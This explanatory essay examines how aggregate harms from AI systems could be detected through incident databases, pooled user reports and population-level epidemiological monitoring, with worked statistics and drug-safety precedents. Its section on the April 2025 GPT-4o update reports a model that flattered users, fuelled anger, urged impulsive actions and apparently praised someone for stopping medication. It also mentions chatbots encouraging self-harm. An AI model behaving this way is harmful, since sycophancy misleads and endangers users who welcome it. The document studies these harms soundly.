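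### Incident databases and the news

Researchers have been collecting reports of AI incidents since before these laws existed. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes how the best-known collections work. The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, a similar repository, invite submissions from the public, filter them and publish the result. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor crawls the web for media reports and classifies them. Both methods count a harm only after a journalist or volunteer has noticed it.

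Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) drew on all three for *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, a study of 1,331 incidents involving children. The OECD monitor supplied 1,143 (86%) of them. Each incident had to be a discrete event or episode, made public through credible reporting, with enough detail to classify the harm and what went wrong. The most common harms were psychological or involved children's dignity and how they are depicted. Jiao and colleagues recognise that this finding reflects what gets reported. They list reporting bias among the threats to their results and avoid causal claims.

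The researchers coded incidents separately for harm to an individual and harm to the population, but the population code did not capture harms that appear only in aggregate. In one case, pupils at a school in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to make fake nude images of their classmates. The researchers coded the sexualisation of the girls as the individual harm and the spread of toxic content as the population harm. The second code was a judgement about the wider significance of a known event, and nobody had measured a change in any population. A harm that never surfaced as an event could not enter the dataset.

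In another case, a fourteen-year-old died by suicide after a relationship of several months with a Character.AI chatbot. Jiao and colleagues observe that such a relationship can end in harm without any single exchange crossing a safety threshold. This slow harm resembles a welcomed harm, but it became an incident because it ended in a death. If similar chatbots left a hundred thousand other teenagers somewhat lonelier, there would be no event to report.

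An aggregate harm can also be recorded as an incident once researchers have found it and journalists have written about it. The biased health-risk score could then be one entry, and the handcuffing of a student near Baltimore, after a school's AI weapons detector mistook the student's bag of chips for a gun, could be another. A tally of incidents would give the two cases equal weight, even though tools like the health-risk score rated about 200 million people a year.

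### What older industries do

Wei and Heim also reviewed incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Eight of the nine have some form of incident reporting beyond independent databases. In AI, such databases lack support from companies and often lack the information engineers would need to prevent a repeat.

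They found that reporting systems rarely combine learning from accidents with holding companies to account, because people who fear a fine are less willing to volunteer what went wrong. Several separate systems may work better than one. This is a problem for current AI laws, which attach penalties to the same reports that people are supposed to learn from. Hoefer makes the related point that a candid report could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to an engineer.

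Good coverage also requires reports from many kinds of people. The US Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers. One study that Wei and Heim cite estimated that the agency's systems captured 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Employees of the air traffic service supplied 7% of the reports and added detail to another 7%. This coverage is impressive, but a bird strike is easy to notice, and it is obvious what the aircraft hit.

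Pesticides are a better comparison because they can harm both the workers who handle them and consumers far away. Poison control centres, doctors, laboratories, hospitals, state governments and several federal and international bodies all report or share data. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, one of the federal bodies, surveys employers instead of waiting for them to report. Incident reports are therefore only part of the system in the industry whose harms look most like AI's diffuse harms.

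### Harm without an event

The main objection to the narrow view is that an aggregate harm gives a company no specific event to report. A company whose system caused 20,000 extra hospital stays could not name a patient, a date or a fault. Lowering the severity threshold or including near misses would not help, because the company would still need to identify an event. The EU's fundamental-rights provision is a partial exception, but only after someone has done the statistical analysis. The company's clean record might reassure a regulator with no other evidence.

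A defender of this approach can reply that incident reporting does not have to cover every harm. Public-health researchers, not air-crash investigators, are expected to find out whether aircraft noise raises blood pressure near airports. Similarly, equality law can deal with biased hiring, medical-device law with diagnostic tools and consumer law with manipulative products. If legislators made incident reporting cover all of these problems, they would make the reporting triggers even less clear and urgent cases harder to find.

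The argument that other laws cover aggregate harms is a good reason to keep incident reports narrow, but it justifies the whole arrangement only if someone is actually looking for harm under those laws. Equality law depends mostly on claims from rejected applicants, who usually don't know they have a claim. It is hard to say which law would apply to essays that grow more alike, or to a companion app that flatters its users without deceiving them. The argument is most convincing in a field such as medicine, which already has regulators and health statistics, and least convincing for general-purpose assistants, whose effects are spread across so many fields that no one agency has much reason to measure them.

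## The case for pooling individual reports

Even if no agency has much reason to measure the effects of a general-purpose assistant, its users can still report what is going wrong. Supporters of pooling accept that a single complaint about an aggregate harm proves almost nothing, but they argue that thousands of reports about the same system, analysed together, can show a pattern that no single user could see.

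### Fire alarms and police patrols

The idea of relying on affected people to report problems is older than AI. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, compared two ways for the US Congress to supervise government agencies. In a "police patrol", Congress examines agencies on its own initiative. With "fire alarms", it gives citizens and interest groups ways to complain, and looks into an agency when they do. Fire alarms take less work for Congress because people with a stake in an agency's decisions monitor it.

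McCubbins and Schwartz were answering critics who saw how little Congress monitored agencies and concluded that it had lost control of them. Bawn, in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, notes that the prospect of an alarm can deter some misbehaviour by itself, and that Congress can help the groups it favours by making it easier for them to complain. But Bawn also warns that the agency's decisions affect the people who raise fire alarms, so they may exaggerate, or keep quiet about a failure that suits them.

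Aggregate harm poses a more basic difficulty, because someone has to notice the fire. In April 2025, users of ChatGPT did.

### How users exposed a flattering chatbot

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users whether or not they were right. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

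The fault came from training. In the last stage, OpenAI has a model write responses, scores them using several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed the model's memory, and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the user ratings probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers.

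OpenAI's automated tests gave good results, but none of those it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which small groups of users try different versions. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), drawing on a *New York Times* investigation that interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, reports that users preferred the responses of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. Only the human testers had doubts. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that HH felt off and was too eager to validate the user and keep the conversation going. OpenAI gave the figures more weight than these impressions and launched HH.

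OpenAI therefore had data on many people, but the data was misleading. The A/B test measured whether users liked the model, which is a poor way to detect a harm that users welcome.

Vocal users complained as soon as everyone had the update. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) describes a screenshot in which ChatGPT appeared to tell a user that it was proud of them for coming off their medication. On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. An observer quoted in Fortune suggested that the testers had missed the problem because a flattering answer probably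 wins when someone compares two side by side, but people hate flattery when it is everywhere.

Users had caught in a weekend what the company's tests had missed, but they were lucky that the fault was the kind people share. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* points out that the problems that spread on social media are the ones that make good posts. This one appeared to affect everybody, was easy to illustrate, and was often funny. Likes and reposts crudely pooled individual reports by showing how many people agreed that something was wrong. Faults that affect a small group or look dull in a screenshot don't get pooled this way.

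At about the same time, people on Reddit were describing severe mental health crises in which ChatGPT seemed to have encouraged spiritual delusions. Many had been going on for weeks, so the April update could not be the whole explanation. The threads led to articles in national magazines but nothing as decisive as the rollback. The problem was harder to fix, and Reddit threads and magazine features present individual stories, which are less persuasive evidence about a whole system.

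The rollback also only partly fixed the problem. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known as GG, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries say was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained about "the last couple of" updates. OpenAI kept GG because it was better than its predecessors at mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI had responded to complaints by withdrawing the version that people found ridiculous, but hundreds of millions of them were still using a milder sycophantic version.

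### Pooling reports about one system

Aggregated individual reporting would replace this reliance on luck with a permanent mechanism. People report specific experiences with a particular AI system. An administrator pools the reports over time to work out how the system behaves, and certain findings lead to action, such as reverting to an earlier version. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* distinguishes this from existing incident databases, which cover too many systems to describe any one in detail. The paper reports no known public mechanism of this kind in mainstream use for AI as of June 2026.

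The administrator could be the developer, an organisation that uses the system, or an outsider such as a government agency or charity. A developer can fix the fault, but it can also ignore or hide the findings. An outsider can go to the press or to court, but knows little beyond what the reports contain and may run out of money. A hospital that buys an AI tool for writing up appointments falls between the two. It can collect doctors' notes on the tool's mistakes, look for clusters (such as errors with medicines that patients take on a schedule), and press the supplier to correct them.

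Reports need to be analysed together as well as collected, as two American databases show. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the bank or lender, which has to respond. But the paper reports no known enforcement action or legislation that came from patterns in the database, even though academics have found worrying ones. Staff at the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), run by two federal health agencies, focus less on any single report than on whether people report an event unusually often after a particular vaccine. This is how they first detected several side effects.

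Pooling can also turn a suspicion into evidence. Many drivers for ride-hailing apps believed that the apps underpaid them, but each driver knew only their own fares. The FairFare project combined drivers' pay data, and its statistics helped them organise and led to legislation. Mozilla pooled reports from people who regretted videos they had watched on YouTube, and found that YouTube's recommendations were disproportionately to blame, especially for people who did not speak English. YouTube responded in public but never said whether it had changed its algorithm because of the study.

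### From a share of reports to a relative risk

Dai and colleagues worked out how to use pooled reports to answer one question, which is whether a system harms some groups of people more than others. For each group, the administrator needs its share of the system's users and its share of the reports. Suppose that people over 60 make up 20% of an app's users and send 35% of the reports. They are over-represented by a factor of 1.75. The app may be harming them more than other people, or they may be readier to report, or both. The three quantities fit together exactly:

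over-representation = relative risk × relative over-reporting

Relative risk here is the group's rate of harm divided by the rate for all users. Relative over-reporting is the number of reports per harm in the group, divided by the same figure for all users. Mistaken reports are included, so a group that often wrongly blames the app counts as over-reporting.

Nobody knows the over-reporting figure, but it may be possible to set an upper limit on it. If the over-60s file at most 1.25 times as many reports per harm as the average user, their relative risk is at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4. Suppose the app has 100,000 users and harms 1,000 of them, and the administrator receives 100 reports, or one for every ten harms. At 1.25 times that rate, the over-60s file one report for every eight harms, so their 35 reports correspond to 280 harms. That is 1.4% of the 20,000 users over 60, compared with 1%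 of all users.

The conclusion is only as reliable as the ceiling on over-reporting, which has to come from outside the reports. If the over-60s might file twice as many reports per harm as the average user, their relative risk could be as low as 0.875, which would mean the app harms them less often than the average user.

To find harm early, an administrator would also like to check for a pattern after every report. Ordinary significance tests do not allow this, because a 5% chance of a false alarm applies to a single check, and someone who keeps checking will eventually get one. One method Dai and colleagues use avoids the problem by treating the test as a series of bets. The administrator starts with an imaginary dollar and, before each report arrives, bets that it will come from someone over 60. The odds make this a fair bet if people over 60 send exactly 35% of reports. For one size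 of bet, the money grows by 32.5% when the report comes from someone over 60 and shrinks by 17.5% when it does not.

If the group's true share is 35% or less, the stake does not grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it will *ever* reach $10 is at most one in ten. A stake that does reach $10 is therefore fairly good evidence of a share above 35%, however often the administrator has checked. Testing more groups gives more opportunities for a false alarm, so the threshold rises in proportion to the number of groups, and with 29 groups the stake has to reach $290. Reaching the higher threshold takes less extra time than one might expect, because a winning stake grows exponentially. But if a system harms two groups to the same degree, the test will tend to flag the larger one first.

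### Results for vaccines and mortgages

Dai and colleagues first tried the method on real reports to VAERS of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and used official vaccination figures to estimate each group's share of the vaccinated. They looked for groups whose share of the reports was more than twice their share of the vaccinated, assuming that no group would send in mistaken reports at more than twice the average reporting rate. The betting test processed the reports in the order they arrived and flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241. Raising the threshold from two to three times delayed the first alarm only until 5 April. The studies that confirmed young men as the worst-affected group came later.

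The researchers already knew which condition to look for, although they suggest that doctors' accounts of individual cases in early 2021 could have prompted the same check at the time. Their test also does not account for the base rate. If young men are more prone to myocarditis anyway, they will be over-represented among the reports even if the vaccine is harmless. The test can show who suffers an event most often after vaccination, but a further comparison is needed to find out whether the vaccine caused it.

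No one had collected reports about mortgages, so the researchers had to simulate them. Two journalists, Martinez and Kirchner, had already found racial disparities in 2019 American loan approvals that remained after they accounted for applicants' finances. Dai and colleagues used the same data for about 183,000 applicants at three large lenders, divided into 115 groups by race, sex and age. They counted a refusal as a harm if the applicant's debts were low relative to their income, and simulated three patterns of reporting. The table gives the betting test's average results over 100 random orderings of the reports.

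| Who reports a refusal | Reports needed to show over-representation above 1.2 | True relative risk of the group flagged | Reports needed to show over-representation above 1.8 | True relative risk of the group flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone refused | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mainly applicants with poor finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

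In every row, the groups that the test flagged did, on average, face a much higher risk. This result is better than the theory guarantees. When mainly people with poor finances reported, one group filed 2.7 times as many reports per harm as the average. With reporting that uneven, an over-representation of 1.2 or even 1.8 does not guarantee that a group faces a higher risk. The test presumably did well because the groups that lenders refused most often overall also included many people who should have had a loan. It might do worse on another data set. A quicker but less strict version of the test did perform poorly on this one. Looking for over-representation above 1.6 under the same reporting pattern, it raised an alarm after an average of 271 reports, but the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of only 1.05.

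The simulation also assumed, optimistically, that at least one in ten refused applicants would report, whatever their finances. And it assumed that reporting depended on finances alone. But people who expect discrimination may be more likely than others to report a refusal, or may have given up on complaining, and either would distort the comparison between races. Martinez and Kirchner did not need reports, because American lenders have to disclose data on their mortgage applications. Pooled reports would be more valuable for decisions that no one has to disclose.

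### Which harms pooled reports can reveal

Pooling works best for disparities in decisions that people know about. An applicant who is refused a loan can report the refusal without knowing whether it was unfair, and the pooled reports can then show whether lenders refuse some groups too often. Pooling does not help detect the other main group-level harm, the loss of variety, because no individual experiences it.

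Untraceable harm is harder to detect. The test compares groups of users, so if the 20,000 extra hospital stays in the worked example fell evenly on all users, each group's share of reports would match its share of users and the test would find nothing. One way around this is to group people by something other than age, race or sex. Dai and colleagues suggest that for medicines the groups could be manufacturing batches, and the equivalent for AI is the model version. If half of users had the new version and they sent 70% of the reports, the administrator would have reason to suspect the update, although some of those users might be reporting only because they dislike change.

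Small effects, such as the relative risk of 1.2 in the worked example, are hard to establish even then. If one group of users might over-report by a factor of up to 1.25, the administrator needs to see an over-representation of 1.5 before concluding that the group's relative risk is at least 1.2. A group whose relative risk is 1.2, and which reports as readily as everyone else, will be over-represented by only 1.2, which over-reporting could explain entirely. Collecting more reports would not help, because the uncertainty comes from how people report and not from chance. Pooled reports are therefore much more useful for detecting a large increase in a rare event, such as myocarditis in young men, than a slight increase in a common one.

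When people welcome a harm, those worst affected may write in with praise. In March 2025, a month before the HH update, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe these emails as one of the first signs of trouble. The emails were useful because someone at OpenAI found them strange. People would probably not have sent them through a form headed "report a problem".

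Reports from other people may help here. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* would include the friends and family of ChatGPT users among those who can report, and one of its examples is a person whose partner has been told by a model for two weeks that they are a "chosen one". Ordinary conversation about a product can also be informative. A study of the ChatGPT forum on Reddit found that posts about using the chatbot for therapy, companionship or emotional support grew substantially after GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and that an observer could have spotted the increase almost as it happened. Those posts could not show how common such use was or whether it did any harm, but people could write them without regarding themselves as victims.

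### Reporting events instead of suspicions

VAERS has an advantage over a complaints desk for much the same reason. It takes reports of adverse events after vaccination, so a doctor can report a case of myocarditis without deciding whether the vaccine caused it. Someone who complains about a product usually suspects it already, but hardly anyone has grounds for suspicion when the harm is aggregate. Doctors and manufacturers must also report some events, so VAERS does not depend entirely on patients.

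In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommend adverse event reporting for AI, with mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. A government creating such a system has to decide which events count, what a report should contain, who must or may submit one, and who can see it. Regulators can learn from these reports about harms they had not thought of. But Bommasani and colleagues advise starting with a short, tightly defined list of harms, because broad criteria in other fields have risked burying important reports among trivial ones. A short list makes regulators less likely to learn of unexpected harms, at least at first.

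They also warn that people with a duty to report often fail to do so, even for reactions to vaccines, and that reporting works best for risks that everyone involved wants to find. A developer may not want to learn that its most popular product makes people lonelier. Reading and investigating reports can also be expensive. One estimate put the cost of the US government's mandatory cyber incident reporting in the billions of dollars over ten years, though Bommasani and colleagues think the benefits are probably far greater.

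An AI version of VAERS would start from events that somebody already records, such as psychiatric admissions or emergency hospital stays. A psychiatric ward could ask every patient who arrives with delusions, or a relative, which chatbots the patient had been using and for how many hours a week. Staff would report the answers without judging whether a chatbot had contributed to the delusions. This would include patients who adore their chatbot or have never connected it with their illness.

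A report of delusions in a chatbot user would be harder to interpret than a vaccine report. A vaccination has a date and a batch number, and any myocarditis that follows usually appears within days. A person may talk to several chatbots for months while the companies replace the models behind them. Many patients will have used a chatbot because so many people do. If 30% of patients with delusions had been using one for more than two hours a day, the ward's staff would need to know how many people of the same age and background do so without becoming ill. Those people have nothing to report, so someone would have to survey them.

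## The case for monitoring whole populations

Epidemiologists routinely collect data on people who have nothing to report. They define a population, find out who used a product and who fell ill, and compare the rates of illness among users and non-users. Supporters of active surveillance want a public body to do this for AI systems. Food safety agencies already look for some outbreaks this way. Drug safety is a closer precedent, because a drug, like an AI system, can slightly raise the risk of something that was already common.

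### A painkiller that caused heart attacks

Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx, mostly to people with arthritis, from 1999 until September 2004. More than 80 million people took it, according to *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026). Vioxx raised the risk of heart attack, but many of its users were elderly, and a doctor whose 74-year-old patient had a heart attack had little reason to blame a painkiller.

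In 2000, a Merck trial found about five times as many heart attacks among people taking high-dose Vioxx as among people taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck attributed this to naproxen protecting the heart. David Graham, who worked on drug safety at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), was not reassured. He told the Senate that because millions of people would take Vioxx and heart attacks are common, even a small increase in risk could seriously harm or kill tens of thousands (Graham 2004, *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*). Using the risks from two Merck trials, he estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 139,000 extra heart attacks and sudden deaths in the United States. A more conservative estimate, from his own study of patient records, was nearly 28,000.

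Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, worked out when an analyst could first have linked Vioxx to heart attacks in two kinds of data. In health records covering about 30 million Europeans, the link was visible by the third quarter of 2000, when people taking Vioxx were having heart attacks at 4.5 times the rate of people who were not. In the World Health Organization's database of voluntary reports, heart attacks linked to Vioxx did not cross the alarm threshold until the last quarter of 2004, after Merck had withdrawn the drug. Of the 2,422 such reports the database eventually received, 93% concerned heart attacks that had happened before the withdrawal, but most people reported them only after learning from the news what to suspect.

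This comparison probably overstates the advantage of the health records. Patadia and colleagues did not correct for differences between people who did and did not take Vioxx, and they acknowledge that analysts might have waited six months to a year for new records. They also searched the voluntary reports for "acute myocardial infarction" and two rarer terms, so they may have missed reports that doctors filed simply as "myocardial infarction".

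Better surveillance might not have taken Vioxx off the market much sooner. The FDA had the trial results in 2000 and changed the drug's label in 2002. Graham testified that the new label had no effect on how often doctors prescribed the high dose, and that senior FDA managers still saw no outstanding safety concern six weeks before the withdrawal. Merck withdrew the drug because of another randomised trial. But health records could have weakened the naproxen explanation years earlier. Most people who were not taking Vioxx were presumably not taking naproxen either, so a protective effect of naproxen could not explain why Vioxx users had so many more heart attacks than non-users.

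### How Sentinel answers a question

After the outcry over Vioxx, Congress passed a law in 2007 requiring the FDA to build a national system for finding drug risks in health data (*Annotation analysis for testing drug safety signals using unstructured clinical notes*). The FDA launched the Sentinel Initiative the following year.

Sentinel has no central store of patient records. Insurers and healthcare organisations, known as data partners, keep their own records and convert them to a common format. According to Sentinel Initiative's *How Sentinel Works*, when the FDA has a question, an operations centre sends the partners a computer program, which each partner runs on its own records. Partners review the output and return it with patients' identities removed, and the centre adds up the results. Other programs check the records for missing values and inconsistencies between tables, and staff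 look for unexplained changes since the last update. According to *Common data models and data standards for tabular health data*, Sentinel's data cover 1.3 billion person-years (one person followed for one year is one person-year) from 2000 to 2024.

*Stroke and Bleeding Risks With Non–Vitamin K Oral Anticoagulants* (Bradley, Simon and colleagues, 2026) compared blood thinners that people under 65 take to prevent strokes, using results from five data partners on more than 173,000 patients. Rivaroxaban and apixaban prevented strokes about equally well, but patients who started on rivaroxaban went to hospital with stomach or bowel bleeding at a rate of 10.0 per 1,000 person-years, against 5.4 for those who started on apixaban. Bleeding is a known risk of all blood thinners, so a patient who bled on rivaroxaban could not have known whether apixaban would have prevented it, even though the difference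 is clear in the totals.

### How many people a study needs

In the worked example, 10 in 1,000 people have an emergency hospital stay each year without the AI system and 12 in 1,000 with it. A study of 1,000 users and 1,000 non-users would expect 12 stays and 10 stays, and luck could easily reverse the order. To find out how many people would be enough, statisticians use the *standard error*, which is the typical size of the random error in an estimate. If the true rates are p₀ and p₁ and each group has n people, the standard error of the gap between the two rates is

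√{[p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ n}

By convention, researchers call a gap statistically significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens only 5% of the time when there is no real difference. They also usually want 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of reaching significance when the difference is real. For that, the true gap has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond the cut-off, or 2.80 standard errors from zero. Setting the gap equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives

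n = 2.80² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

n = 7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.011856) ÷ 0.002² ≈ 43,000

The study therefore needs about 43,000 users and 43,000 non-users. The expected number of hospital stays would be 516 among the users and 430 among the non-users. If those 86 extra patients were spread over a year and dozens of hospitals, no doctor would notice the increase.

Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of people. The table keeps the base rate at 10 in 1,000.

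| Stays per 1,000 users | Relative risk | People needed in each group | Extra stays a year among 10 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0 | 2,300 | 100,000 |
| 15 | 1.5 | 7,700 | 50,000 |
| 12 | 1.2 | 43,000 | 20,000 |
| 11 | 1.1 | 163,000 | 10,000 |
| 10.5 | 1.05 | 637,000 | 5,000 |
| 10.1 | 1.01 | 15.6 million | 1,000 |

In the last row, the study needs more users than the system has. Even comparing all 10 million users with 10 million non-users would give only about a 61% chance of detecting a harm that puts 1,000 people in hospital every year.

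Rarer outcomes also need larger studies. If the base rate were 1 in 1,000 instead of 10 in 1,000, detecting a relative risk of 1.2 would take about 431,000 people in each group. Bradley and colleagues, for example, recorded only 34 cases of bleeding inside the skull among patients on rivaroxaban and 35 among the larger number on apixaban. Their best estimate was a 63% higher risk on rivaroxaban, but the data were compatible with a range from 1% lower to 170% higher.

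These numbers are for one comparison that the researchers chose in advance. A body that monitored hundreds of outcomes would also have to deal with false alarms.

### Comparing like with like

A larger sample reduces the effect of luck but does not remove *confounding*, in which some other difference between the groups produces the gap. Suppose an AI system is harmless but appeals especially to people with chronic illnesses. Each year, 28 in 1,000 chronically ill people have an emergency hospital stay, compared with 8 in 1,000 others. If 10% of non-users and 20% of users are chronically ill, the rate will be 10 in 1,000 among non-users and 12 in 1,000 among users. A study of millions of people would confirm that this gap is real, but the system would not be its cause. Confounding can also hide a real harm, for instance if users are younger and fitter than non-users.

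Here, the gap disappears once researchers compare ill users with ill non-users and healthy users with healthy non-users. When there are dozens of differences, they can weight people instead. Bradley and colleagues used each patient's age, sex, illnesses and other medicines to estimate how likely the patient was to receive each drug. They then gave more weight to patients who had received the drug they were less likely to receive. Before weighting, 8.3% of apixaban users and 4.6% of rivaroxaban users had chronic kidney failure. Afterwards, the figures were 7.0% and 6.8%.

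Weighting works only for recorded characteristics. Medical records seldom include loneliness, which could both lead people to a companion app and make them ill. Researchers can address this by choosing a comparison group that is similar from the start. Graham's study covered 1.39 million patients of the health organisation Kaiser Permanente, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Silenced Expert on Safety Warnings for Vioxx, Sen. Grassley Says*. The study compared the 26,748 who took Vioxx with the 40,405 who took a rival painkiller, Celebrex, because both groups needed treatment for pain. The risk of heart attack or sudden death was 3.7 times as high on high-dose Vioxx as on Celebrex, and 1.5 times as high on low-dose Vioxx. A regulator could similarly compare users of two rival chatbots, but this would not reveal a harm that both chatbots cause equally.

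Researchers can also compare people with themselves at earlier times. Moslemzadeh and colleagues did this with British records of Vioxx users who had suffered a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure. In the three months before falling ill, 42% of them had been taking Vioxx, compared with 29% in earlier three-month periods. Fixed traits such as genes cannot explain this difference. The researchers estimated an 83% higher risk, which they could have detected within two years of the drug's launch. When they instead matched the patients with other Vioxx users of the same age, sex and medical practice, they estimated only an 18% higher risk, and detection would have taken three years. The 83% estimate may be too high, because Vioxx was new and its use was growing, so people were more likely to be taking it in a later period whether or not they fell ill. Studies of AI that use this method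 would have the same problem while AI use keeps growing.

### Staggered rollouts

A better comparison is possible if a system reaches different places at different times. Suppose some regions get it in January and the rest a year later. Over that year, hospital stays rise from 10 to 12.5 per 1,000 in the regions that have it and from 11 to 11.5 in the others. Subtracting the second increase from the first gives an estimated effect of 2 per 1,000. This removes permanent differences between regions and anything that affected all of them equally, such as a bad flu season. It still assumes that stays would otherwise have risen by the same amount everywhere, which is most plausible if the regions that went first were chosen at random.

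Comparing regions takes more people than comparing individuals, because residents of a region share doctors, hospitals and disease outbreaks. If each region has m people and a share ρ of the variation in outcomes lies between regions, the required number of people grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 4,300 people per region and a ρ of only 0.001, the factor is about 5.3, so each group needs 53 regions instead of 10. Measuring the same regions before and after the rollout offsets some of this increase.

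The waiting period must also be longer than the harm takes to appear. OpenAI released its sycophantic update to everyone over two days, which left no time to compare hospital stays. A year's delay would be easier to arrange for a tool that a health service buys for its hospitals than for a consumer chatbot. If the tool turns out to be good, the delay would deny its benefits to the people who wait.

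### When almost everyone is exposed

Geoffrey Rose remarked that if everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, studies of individuals would suggest that lung cancer was a genetic disease. A widely used AI system creates the same difficulty because it leaves few non-users for comparison. In the worked example, a study needs at least 19,000 non-users, however many users it includes. The few people who do not use the system are also likely to be unusual, perhaps very old, very poor or opposed to technology.

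Researchers can compare heavy chatbot users with light ones, although the two groups also differ in other ways. They can also study how the whole population changed over time. *The Tell-Tale Heart* found that hospital stays for heart attacks rose by 18.5% while Vioxx was on the market, and that these stays closely tracked prescriptions of Vioxx and Celebrex (a correlation of 0.93). Stays for appendicitis, pneumonia and influenza, and swelling of the main artery in the abdomen did not follow the same pattern, so people were not simply going to hospital more often.

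The drugs probably don't account for the whole increase, though. If they doubled the risk of heart attack, nearly one in five people at risk would have had to take them to produce a rise of 18.5%. Other changes, such as a more sensitive test for heart attacks, would also have increased the number of diagnoses without affecting appendicitis. Trends like these are better for raising a suspicion than for confirming it, and they require measurements from before the product arrived, which can't be collected later.

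### Estimating trends from public data

AI has no equivalent of Sentinel, so Mengesha and colleagues designed a framework for analysts who have to work with public information. The framework is meant to show whether a harm is becoming more or less common relative to how much AI is used.

The analyst starts with a *monitoring question*, which specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count and over what period. The analyst then estimates the number of harmful events and the amount of exposure separately, for two periods. The result is only as trustworthy as the weaker of these two estimates. For each estimate, the analyst uses direct measurement by an authoritative source if it exists, combines partial sources if it doesn't, and asks experts for a plausible range as a last resort. If the range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts cannot agree, the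 analyst abstains.

Dividing harm by exposure gives a rate for each period, and the changes in the rate and in exposure determine one of four trajectories:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per exposure rising** | *Escalating*: investigate urgently and consider regulation | *Concentrating*: protect the people still exposed |
| **Harm per exposure falling** | *Mitigating*: keep monitoring in case safeguards fail | *Receding*: continue the current approach |

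If the analyst cannot establish both directions, the question is *unclassifiable*. Mengesha and colleagues consider this finding useful because it identifies data that someone should collect.

### Chatbots and self-harm

The main case concerns conversations in which Americans seek support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. A harmful event occurs when a chatbot encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it. The two periods are 2024 and 2025.

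They first looked for recorded cases. An AI model searched the AI Incident Database and estimated how many cases each matching entry represented. It counted two for 2024, both suicides, and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. The 2025 total comes from twelve entries, two of which account for nearly all of it. One is about OpenAI's statement on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other is about chatbot characters that appeared designed to promote various harms. Of the rest, six concern individual people and three describe safety tests. In the OECD's incident monitor, after removing duplicates and general stories, the researchers found one case in 2024 and four in 2025. The number of recorded cases for 2025 could be 4 or 110,025, depending on the database and on whether a news story about a pattern counts as one case or thousands. The framework uses such counts only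 as a minimum.

For their main estimates, the researchers combined partial sources:

1. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and 850 million in December 2025. From its share of web traffic and the share of its users who are American (about 18%), they estimated that weekly American users of all chatbots rose from 34 million to 243 million.
2. OpenAI had reported that around 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Applying this figure to every chatbot and every month gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
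3. From OpenAI's tests of successive models, they estimated that 60% of responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gave 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

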